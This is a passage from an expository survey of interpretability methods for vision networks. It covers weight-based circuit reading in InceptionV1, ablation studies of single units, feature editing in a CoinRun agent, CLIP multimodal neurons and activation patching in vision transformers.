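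Simple shapes are a poor substitute for photographs in later layers. Pospisil and colleagues compared the best photograph with the best shape for the ten units in each layer that their model described best. In the second to fourth layers of AlexNet, the photograph excited the units about twice as strongly as the shape did, and in the last layer more than eight times as strongly. The last-layer units still ranked the shapes sensibly. The "red wolf" unit, for instance, favoured shapes with points like upright ears. But an outline evidently supplies only a small part of what excites such a unit.

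The three-dimensional model that Olah and colleagues proposed for dogs' heads would provide more realistic stimuli, because a computer can render it from any angle. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, had already done this with other objects, including 1,261 models of chairs and 485 of cars. They varied the viewpoint, position, size, lighting and colour, and recorded whole layers. They then split the activations *F* into one part for each property *k* and a remainder Δ, in such a way that the variances add up:

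$$\mathrm{var}(F)=\sum_k \mathrm{var}(F_k)+\mathrm{var}(\Delta)$$

Here *F_k* is the average activation at each value of property *k*, minus the overall average. The same sum works for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for a Labrador facing either way and 0 for a poodle. All of its variance comes from the breed and none from the pose. If its activation is instead 8 for a Labrador facing left and 0 otherwise, the breed, the pose and the remainder each account for a third of the variance, because neither property alone predicts the response.

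The shares changed as follows over three late layers of AlexNet. "Viewpoint" averages the experiments that varied the angle, the position or the size, and "style" is the difference between individual chairs or between individual cars.

| AlexNet layer | Viewpoint | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| fc6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |

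The later layers depend less on the viewpoint and more on which object is present. To check that the results had some bearing on photographs, Aubry and Russell also matched photographs of chairs to rendered views by comparing activations, and estimated each chair's angle from its best match. The error was below 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs with pool5 but only 26% with fc7, as one would expect if fc7 discards the viewpoint.

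Renderings can also reveal partial invariance, which a label such as "pose-invariant" would obscure. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes units in late layers that respond similarly to the left and right profiles of an object. A tuning curve for viewing angle would show this as two matching peaks, a pattern that would be hard to see in responses to photographs of heads in assorted poses.

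Image generators make it easier to vary complicated things. MAIA, the agent presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), used them to describe neurons about as well as human experts did. A successor, presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can edit an image from a written instruction, so the original and the edit form a controlled comparison. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that images generated from verbal hypotheses about monkey neurons drove responses toward the same extremes as the original most and least exciting images, though not always to the same levels.

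Images edited by written instruction can test whether ears matter to a neuron, but they are less suited to plotting a tuning curve. An instruction to turn a dog's head by 30 degrees may not produce exactly 30 degrees, and it may also change the fur or the light. A rendered 3D model looks less natural, but its angle is known and everything else stays the same.

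## Reading computations from the weights

A tuning curve shows what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes the response. The computation is in the weights, and researchers can look up every weight in an artificial network. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that neuroscientists can't do this for a brain, because even a complete map of its connections would show only which cells connect, not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

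Before the Circuits thread, researchers had paid little attention to weights beyond the first layer. They could display a first-layer filter as a small colour picture because its weights apply directly to red, green and blue, but filters in later layers apply to dozens or hundreds of channels and can't be displayed this way.

### The grid between two channels

If a researcher picks one channel in a layer and one in the layer below, the weights between them form a small grid, with one number for each position that the filter covers. For a 3 × 3 filter, it might look like this:

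$$\begin{pmatrix}+1&0&-1\\+2&0&-2\\+1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the lower channel detects fine texture. Fine texture at a position with a positive weight excites the later neuron, and fine texture at a position with a negative weight inhibits it. If the lower channel has an activation of 1 at all nine positions, the contributions cancel. If it has an activation of 1 in the left column only, they add up to 4. The later neuron therefore responds when there is fine texture on the left and none on the right.

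To make such grids readable, Olah's group labels them with the synthesised picture for each channel.

The 1 × 1 convolutions at the start of InceptionV1's 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches add a complication. They form a bottleneck, whose channels often mix unrelated things and are hard to label. Olah's group therefore multiplies the two sets of weights and skips the bottleneck:

$$W(i,j,c)=\sum_m v(i,j,m)\,u(m,c)$$

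Here *u*(*m*, *c*) is the weight from channel *c* of the layer below to bottleneck channel *m*, and *v*(*i*, *j*, *m*) is the weight from bottleneck channel *m* to the later neuron at position (*i*, *j*). In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck has 32 channels and the layer below has 256. Each neuron in the branch has 25 × 256 = 6,400 of these "expanded weights".

The product ignores the ReLU after the bottleneck, so the expanded weights are exact only when no bottleneck value is negative.

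### What the ReLU contributes

An example with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Filter A has a weight of +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right one, and filter B has the opposite weights. A neuron in the next layer adds the two results, each with a weight of +1.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | A after ReLU | B after ReLU | Next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
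| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next neuron detects an edge regardless of which side is dark. The complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 work this way. They receive excitation from filters with opposite weights.

The expanded weights, however, are 1 × (+1, −1) + 1 × (−1, +1) = (0, 0), as if the neuron ignored both pixels. An expanded weight of zero can therefore mean either that there is no connection or that two strong connections cancel.

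The same thing happens in unit 345 of mixed3b, the boundary detector excited by high-low frequency detectors of both directions. Channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences those detectors, but its expanded weights to unit 345 are close to zero.

*Visualizing Weights* suggests looking at gradients instead, either for one photograph or for the input that maximizes the gradient. In the two-pixel case, the gradient with respect to the left pixel is +1 when the left pixel is brighter and −1 when the right pixel is brighter. Either value shows the connection that the expanded weights don't show.

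### Displays for thousands of weights

A neuron has a grid for every channel below it, so the simplest display shows only the grids with the largest weights, side by side. *Visualizing Weights* also describes ways to compress the rest.

One way to display a neuron's weights is to keep the positions separate and merge the channels. At each position the neuron has one weight per lower channel. Together these weights form a direction, and the program can synthesise a picture for it. For a car detector, the pictures show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. If the neuron responds to two unrelated things at the same position, the display has only one picture for both.

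Another way is to look for groups of lower channels that the neuron uses alike. Voss and colleagues adapt the factorisation that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied to activations:

$$W(i,j,c)\approx\sum_f S_f(i,j)\,C_f(c),\qquad C_f\ge 0$$

Each *C_f* is a nonnegative mixture of channels, but its map *S_f* can have negative values because the same group of channels may excite the neuron in one place and inhibit it in another. With three groups, the program can show their maps as the red, green and blue of one small image. These images let a researcher compare the spatial patterns of many neurons at a glance, but they don't show what the neurons detect.

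Expanded weights can also reveal a simple effect that several layers produce together. Unit 208 of mixed3b combines channels that each contrast colour with black and white. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these channels jointly detect an absence of colour in the centre. Weights expanded across more layers typically form smooth blobs like drawings of electron orbitals, which Voss and colleagues don't know how to interpret.

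The groups also have drawbacks. The network applies its ReLU to individual channels, so a group doesn't behave as a unit in the computation. Each neuron has its own groups, which makes it hard to combine results from different neurons. For a boundary detector, a single group contains the detectors for both directions of change, which hides structure that a researcher would want to see.

### Curves built from smaller curves

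The full-size curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in the layer below. Olah and colleagues show the grid of weights between a small-curve detector and a full-size one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The full-size detector fires when small curves lie along a larger one, each pointing in the larger curve's direction at that point.

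The exact direction changes along the path. Neighbouring positions in these layers are 8 pixels apart, so the outer positions of a 5 × 5 filter are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns about 31 degrees, nearly the 36-degree average gap between the orientations of the ten curve detectors. A small-curve detector that is slightly off the preferred orientation should therefore fit one end of the arc better than the other. In the actual grids, such detectors often have larger weights at the end they match.

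Small curves in the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron all along the path. This may explain why the detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to an upside-down curve, an effect called an echo, while those in mixed3b do not. Suppose the arch detector in mixed3a gives 10 for an arch and 3 for a bowl, and the bowl detector gives the reverse. If a later arch detector has a weight of 1 from the arch detector and −0.5 from the bowl detector, it gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 for an arch and 3 − 5 = −2 for a bowl. The ReLU turns the −2 into zero, which removes the echo.

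### Fine detail on one side, coarse on the other

The weights suggest that the network builds its high-low frequency detectors by arranging parts without a direction in space, rather than from parts that already have a direction, such as channels that respond to different textures on their two sides. Most of the strong weights to one of these detectors, unit 110 of mixed3a, come from two kinds of channel in conv2d2. Channels of one kind excite the unit on the left and inhibit it on the right, and channels of the other kind do the opposite.

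According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, every detector in the family takes input from the same two clusters of channels, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Only the spatial pattern of the weights differs between detectors. To check what the clusters respond to, the researchers factorised the weights of six detectors into two groups and recorded each group's response to drawn wave patterns. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the waves' angle.

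The bottleneck forces the weights through a few mixtures of channels, much like a factorisation, so it could have created this tidy result. However, the researchers also found a fine group and a coarse group in networks without a bottleneck.

Unit 345, a boundary detector, combines this cue with excitation from edge detectors, colour contrast and detectors for the ends of lines. Its weight grids for the two opposite high-low detectors look alike, each with a vertical line of positive weights.

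### Dog heads that face left or right

The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both then excite a neuron that responds to heads facing either way. The network detects the cases separately and then combines them, a pattern Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". The two-pixel edge detector is a small example of the same pattern.

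The inhibition between the pathways has a side effect. If *L* and *R* are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a simplified version of the circuit computes

$$\max(0,L-R)+\max(0,R-L)=|L-R|$$

The result is 4 when *L* = 5 and *R* = 1, or the reverse, and 0 when both are 5. The circuit therefore behaves a little like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The real circuit is less strict, because some parts of a head also influence the last neuron without going through either pathway.

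The positions in the grids also fit the description. Head detectors excite the channels for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of excitation for the two orientations extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts meet at the same point.

A much cruder neuron, one that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, would also respond to a dog's head facing either way. The synthesised dog head didn't rule this explanation out, because its geometry was impossible. The weights are evidence against it, but they aren't conclusive because some connections bypass the pathways.

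If this reading of the weights is right, removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face right. Olah (2020), in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that the network misclassifies right-facing animals without it. This prediction is more demanding than one of lower accuracy alone, because general damage to dog detection would not depend on which way the animal faces.

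### Families of neurons and symmetric weights

Rotated and mirrored copies of the same circuit appear throughout the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe them with a term from mathematics. A function *f* is equivariant if a change *g* to its input produces a corresponding change in its output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

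For the curve detectors, *f* lists the ten activations at one position and *g* rotates the picture by 36 degrees, which moves each activation to the next neuron on the list. Real families satisfy the equation only approximately, and some are missing a neuron. An invariant neuron, by contrast, keeps the same activation when the picture changes.

Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become common in the middle of the network. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the larger ones in later layers, and some colour detectors form families that cover different hues. Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as detectors for dogs' heads that are similar except for the length of the snout. These fit the mathematical definition poorly because no simple operation on a photograph lengthens a snout.

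Symmetry among neurons comes from symmetry in the weights. If *T* rotates every neuron to its counterpart, the weights between neurons *a* and *b* satisfy, again approximately,

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where *T* also rotates the grid itself. Ten small-curve detectors and ten full-size ones would have 100 grids between them. With perfect symmetry only the difference in angle would matter, so a researcher could read ten grids and get the other 90 by rotation.

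The high-low frequency circuit combines parts that have no direction into a family of detectors, each tuned to a different direction. Another circuit does the reverse, combining colour-contrast detectors at many angles into one that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. Its weights follow the same pattern, with inputs and outputs swapped. A third kind of circuit connects one family to another. For example, colour contrast across a line excites a line detector, while contrast in the perpendicular direction inhibits it, and the hues make little difference.

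Olah and colleagues also used this idea to predict that, if the families in InceptionV1 are real, similar ones should appear in a network whose design imposes the symmetry. To test this, they trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. In mixed3b, the new network had counterparts of the families for curves, boundaries, parting fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out).

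The design guaranteed rotated copies of some features, but it didn't specify curves or fur, so the test could have failed. Still, Olah and colleagues judged the likeness themselves from synthesised pictures. The network's accuracy was also "abysmal" because they hadn't tuned it, so the result doesn't show that an accurate network would develop the same features under this design.

### A curve detector with weights set by hand

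The most ambitious test of a reading of the weights is to rebuild the mechanism from scratch. *Curve Circuits* does this for the curve detectors. It describes the algorithm found in the trained network's weights, then implements it in a new network by setting the weights by hand, without copying the trained weights.

In this algorithm, Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors. These combine into better line detectors and detectors for small curves, which then combine into detectors for full-size curves. At each step, weights along the tangent excite the next neuron. According to Olah, the reconstruction covers hundreds of neurons over five layers and about 50,000 weights. Researchers don't have to choose each weight separately, because they can rotate a template for one orientation to get the others.

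The handmade neurons respond to drawn curves much as the originals do, which shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce this behaviour. A mistaken algorithm would probably have produced neurons that fired at the wrong angles or not at all, so this one is hard to dismiss as an after-the-fact explanation.

However, unlike the originals, the handmade detectors don't tolerate different colours and textures, so the description covers the shape part of the mechanism better than the rest.

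Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, makes a stronger claim in *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of 200 concrete open problems in the field. He writes that the researchers inserted their neurons into the original network and "(mostly)" recovered its performance. But he warns that image models are outside his expertise. He also lists as open problems how well one can hand-code the detectors with colour included and how much of the original performance one can recover. His summary is therefore no substitute for measuring the accuracy.

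Nanda also proposes checking explanations with Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. He expects this to be difficult for images, because inputs that differ in only one controlled way are hard to construct.

### Branches and bands

Some regularities in the weights involve whole layers. For instance, all thirty curve-related channels of mixed3b sit in one branch. This could have been a peculiarity of one network, so *Branch Specialization* compares that network with others, starting with AlexNet. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other.

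The same division appears whenever researchers retrain AlexNet. It also appears in other architectures when researchers split the first few layers in two, even if they train the network on the scene photographs of Places instead of ImageNet. So a chance set of initial weights or a particular set of training images is not a good explanation for the division.

Voss and colleagues then asked whether the split creates the division or only reveals it. They studied the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. Ignoring the weights' signs, they applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the strongest patterns in a table of numbers. The main pattern separated colour channels from black-and-white ones, so the two kinds tend to connect to different channels in the next layer. The second pattern seemed to correspond to frequency.

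This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its channels by frequency. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches in the first layer. One branch developed high-frequency black-and-white filters, another mostly medium-frequency black-and-white filters, a third medium-frequency colour filters and the last low-frequency colour filters. The prediction held in a different kind of network from the one that prompted it, but they tested only one small model.

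The evidence is weaker in later layers. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters in the later layers of AlexNet, but couldn't be confident that they weren't finding patterns in noise. Specialisation is clearest where a branch is small compared with its layer, and in InceptionV1 the smallest branch also has the largest filters. The contrast between mixed3a and mixed3b is evidence against filter size being the whole explanation, but networks that vary branch size and filter size separately would be a better test.

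Weight banding appears near the end of the network. When Voss and colleagues compressed the filters in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed5b into coloured images, they saw horizontal stripes. They report the same pattern in the last few layers of models that average each channel over all positions after their convolutional layers.

A filter with horizontal stripes can distinguish above from below but hardly left from right. The averaging step then discards all information about position. The stripes may form because these layers are the network's last opportunity to use vertical arrangement, such as sky above ground. If so, networks without the averaging step should not develop the stripes, and networks trained on photographs turned on their side should develop vertical ones.

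### Whether a reading can fail

Olah and colleagues call circuits "very much falsifiable". The handmade curve detectors and the four-branch network support this, because both could have turned out differently. But a researcher can protect a prediction about weights from being refuted by relabeling a neuron at either end of a connection.

Channel 181 of conv2d2, for example, appeared to respond to a contrast between two textures, so its weights to the high-low frequency detector in unit 70 of mixed3a should have formed a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they followed the pattern for fine texture. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* suggests that the channel may respond more strongly to high frequencies than to the contrast. This may well be right, but the channel's label was changed to fit the weights, so their agreement doesn't confirm the reading. Showing the network a few drawn patterns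 would test the new label.

The published examples are also not a fair sample. Olah and colleagues say they picked their four curve detectors for clean weights and even spacing, and their colour detectors for a straightforward circuit. This is reasonable for teaching, but it doesn't show how many circuits are equally clear. The group's catalogue of early layers partly makes up for this by letting readers click on any of its channels and see the weights to the 50 channels it is most connected to in each neighbouring layer.

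Fifty channels still leave out most of the connections. Whether the omitted connections matter depends on their signs and inputs as well as their sizes. Suppose that, of the 6,400 expanded weights of a neuron in mixed3b's 5 × 5 branch, 25 have a size of 1 and the other 6,375 a size of 0.02, and that every input is 1. If the small weights have random signs, they typically add up to about 1.6 in either direction, which is negligible beside the 25 from the large ones. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 127.5, about five times the total from the large ones. Real cases will lie between these extremes, and the effect can vary between photographs because each one activates different channels.

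Recent experiments partly support the practice of starting with large weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed groups of neurons according to the size of their weights and then retrained the networks. Without the top 10%, two ResNets stayed near chance accuracy (10%) on a ten-class task, even after 20 passes through the training data. Most of this damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. When neurons with smaller weights were removed, retraining restored the accuracy. However, those neurons may still have contributed to the original network, since recovery shows only that other neurons can take over their work.

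*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that an extracted circuit is complete. In one experiment, researchers kept a circuit extracted from CLIP, obscured the other features with noise and then restored the most active of them. Restoring 3% of those features brought the output score to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. When they kept a random circuit instead, the score stayed near the baseline however many other features they restored. The extracted circuit was therefore necessary, but it depended on a small set of features that the extraction had missed.

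Even if small weights prove harmless, reading the rest takes a lot of work. The curve circuit, one of the most closely studied parts of any vision network, has about 50,000 weights, less than 1% of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1. Symmetry reduces the work, but Olah and colleagues note that someone first has to find the families by looking through neurons. One member of a family may also have slightly different connections from the rest, and a researcher who reads only one template will miss the difference.

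*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) argues that larger models and harder tasks will require programs that find both the features and the relevant connections. Andrade (2025) does part of this by pruning AlexNet's weights, starting with the least important, to isolate the circuit for one category of object. Such a program can narrow down which connections matter for an output, but someone still has to work out what those connections compute.

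A program of this kind would also have to examine combinations of channels, because the extra curve detectors Gorton found are directions spread over several channels.

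## Tests that switch off or edit hidden units

A unit can respond to something without the network using that response. In one photograph Zeiler and Fergus studied, the most active channel responded to faces, but the network's label depended on the dog. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers set the unit's activation to zero for every image, a procedure called ablation, and measure how the output changes. If the network uses a unit that detects beds, ablating that unit should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms but not waterfalls.

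### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones that matter most. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same mean for every class scores 0.

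Researchers removed units one at a time from a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much its removal harmed performance (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. In the ResNet-50, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

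Morcos and colleagues also removed more and more units from networks. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. The team then trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. The five that did best on new photographs withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The team concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods such as synthesising an image for a single unit "may be misleading".

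But selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for a feature. If a fur detector fired equally for 400 animal classes and never for the other 600, its class selectivity score would be only 0.43. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita measured it for one feature, orientation, in 2018 and found that removing strongly selective units hurt accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.

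### Damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals on AlexNet and ResNet18, but measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 of the fifth layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

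Such losses barely change overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of the average. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy by 50 points in one class and doesn't affect the others, while removing unit B lowers it by 1 point in every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by 1 point without B, so B looks about seven times as important, even though the network can no longer do one of its tasks properly without A.

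The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that switching off a selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but reduces accuracy more on the class that suffers most. A simple classifier trained on the responses of units in three AlexNets correctly predicted the worst-affected class for about 39% of the units in two others.

The largest of 365 measured losses tends to be an overestimate, because chance differences between classes partly determine which is largest. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activation space instead of units. The same bias applies to the control, but its largest losses were smaller than those from removing units, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

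Training also affects how much a single unit matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained the fifth layer with dropout, which switches off half of its channels at random at each training step, removing one unit lowered accuracy on any class much less. That layer also had far fewer interpretable units, as measured by Network Dissection.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues used a stricter design on a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training photographs, then removed whole sets of units and measured the effect on separate photographs. They scored how accurately the network told one class from all the others, weighting the two groups equally, so guessing gives 50%.

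The four units most important for recognising "ski resort", out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the score from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. If the network rarely gives the label to other scenes, it went from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 28% without the four units and about 7% without the 20. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

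When Bau and colleagues instead kept only the top 20 units, the ski-resort score was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. On average across classes, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that best matched a labelled concept were usually important to many classes, as one would expect of a tree detector, since trees help to identify many kinds of scene.

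### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues then applied the method to an image generator. The generator computes the activity of its hidden units before it produces the picture, so a unit that is active wherever trees appear may help produce them.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had hidden them. This is good evidence that the units affect trees specifically, because general damage would have spoiled the buildings too.

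Switching on 20 door units at a location on a building added a door there, especially if the location already had a window. The door's size and style suited the building. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the rest of the network computes, so "door unit" only partly describes their role.

### An agent that stops seeing buzzsaws

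In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. A program generates each level at random. The network learned by trial and error, and outputs an action and an estimate of its chance of success.

Hilton and colleagues looked for features by estimating how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributed to the estimate of success, then factorising these contributions into a few directions. Some directions corresponded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. These directions explained some of the network's errors. In one frame, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw.

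To blind the agent to a feature with direction *v*, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone. If they had identified the features correctly, each edited agent should run into the objects it could no longer detect and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

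| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both predictions held. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is probably a side effect, since enemies can turn round. The last row shows that the first edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, because the original agent hit them much more often when they were invisible than the edited agent did. Repeating the edit produced at most about half the effect of full blindness before it harmed other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

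### Diverse levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues could interpret features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features of a certain kind, such as features for whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. An agent that sees only 100 levels can memorise them, and may rely on background details that happen to show how near the end is. An agent that trains on endless new levels has to recognise coins and enemies wherever they appear.

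To test this, they trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows averages over each pair of agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
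| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess the number of training levels from the agent's estimates of success, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

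CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but uses only a few visual patterns, and images synthesised for the agent's hidden units were shapeless clouds of colour. Under the hypothesis, more varied graphics should make these images clearer, but they did not improve when Hilton and colleagues randomised the characters and objects and added noise. They suggest that the agent could still win by spotting a few small groups of pixels, in which case more varied data would help only if the variation mattered to the task.

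### Units that respond to pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. Unit 244 near the end of one CLIP network responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". They compare it with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones. OpenAI likened the Spider-Man unit to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

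If the same units respond to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else might make CLIP mislabel it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed these typographic attacks after the team discovered that the network used text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked. OpenAI reported that even photographs of handwritten words could often fool the model.

Like the baseball patches derived from activation atlases, these attacks change the image, not the network. They show that written words affect the label, but not that unit 244 or any other particular unit causes this effect. Descriptions of single units also have limits. Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the study, found that some units behave differently at medium and strong activations.

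### States the network never meets

Removing a unit can put the network in a state that no photograph produces. Accuracy may then fall because later layers cannot handle the unfamiliar activations, whether or not they needed the missing information.

Zero is a more unusual value for some units than for others. Unit 379 of mixed3b, the curve detector studied in most detail, fires in only about 11% of cases, so its normal value after the ReLU is zero. Fixing it at its mean would make it respond weakly even when no curve is present. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. But when Bau and colleagues set 492 of 512 units to zero at once, they almost certainly put the network in a state it had never been in.

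The best reply to this objection is that the damage is specific. Unfamiliar activations could make a network worse in general, but they would not easily explain why one edited agent runs into buzzsaws and another runs into enemies.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a score depends on the larger of two equally active units, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, even though the network uses both. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant, as the agent's second way of detecting buzzsaws shows.

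*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present. Ablation can show that this network uses a selective unit, but not that networks need to develop such units. To test whether they do, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers class selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial examples, while less made them more robust to naturalistic distortions. The 2023 paper itself reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

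### Activation patching in vision transformers

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value for a second image instead of with zero. Each inserted value then comes from a real run of the network, but the combination of values from two images may still be unlike those the network normally produces.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used this to find circuits in two vision transformers, a classifier and a version of CLIP. In a transformer, each attention head and each feed-forward step adds its output to a running total, which later parts take as input. Żukowska and colleagues treat these parts as the nodes of a graph and each contribution from one part to a later one as an edge. Because the contributions add up, they can change one edge and leave the others alone. Their method, Vi-CD, works as follows:

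1. Take 128 photographs of one class, such as zebras, that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the animal and filling the gap with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and record every contribution.
4. Replace the contribution along one edge with its value from the corrupted copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, leave the edge out of the circuit.
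5. Repeat for the other edges, keeping the earlier replacements in place.

At any stage, the input to part *v* is

$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where *r_u* is the contribution of an earlier part *u*, *x* is the photograph and *x̃* its corrupted copy. The indicator *i_uv* is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not.

A circuit is faithful if the network classifies almost as accurately when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original photograph. In the classifier, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best of the faster methods, which estimate each edge's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

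The corrupted copy keeps the background, so the edges outside the circuit still supply all the network's information about the savannah. The circuit is sufficient to recognise the zebra only with that information. The accuracy also covers only photographs of the target class, so a circuit could score well even if it also classified horses as zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by combining the circuits of two classes. The combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training.

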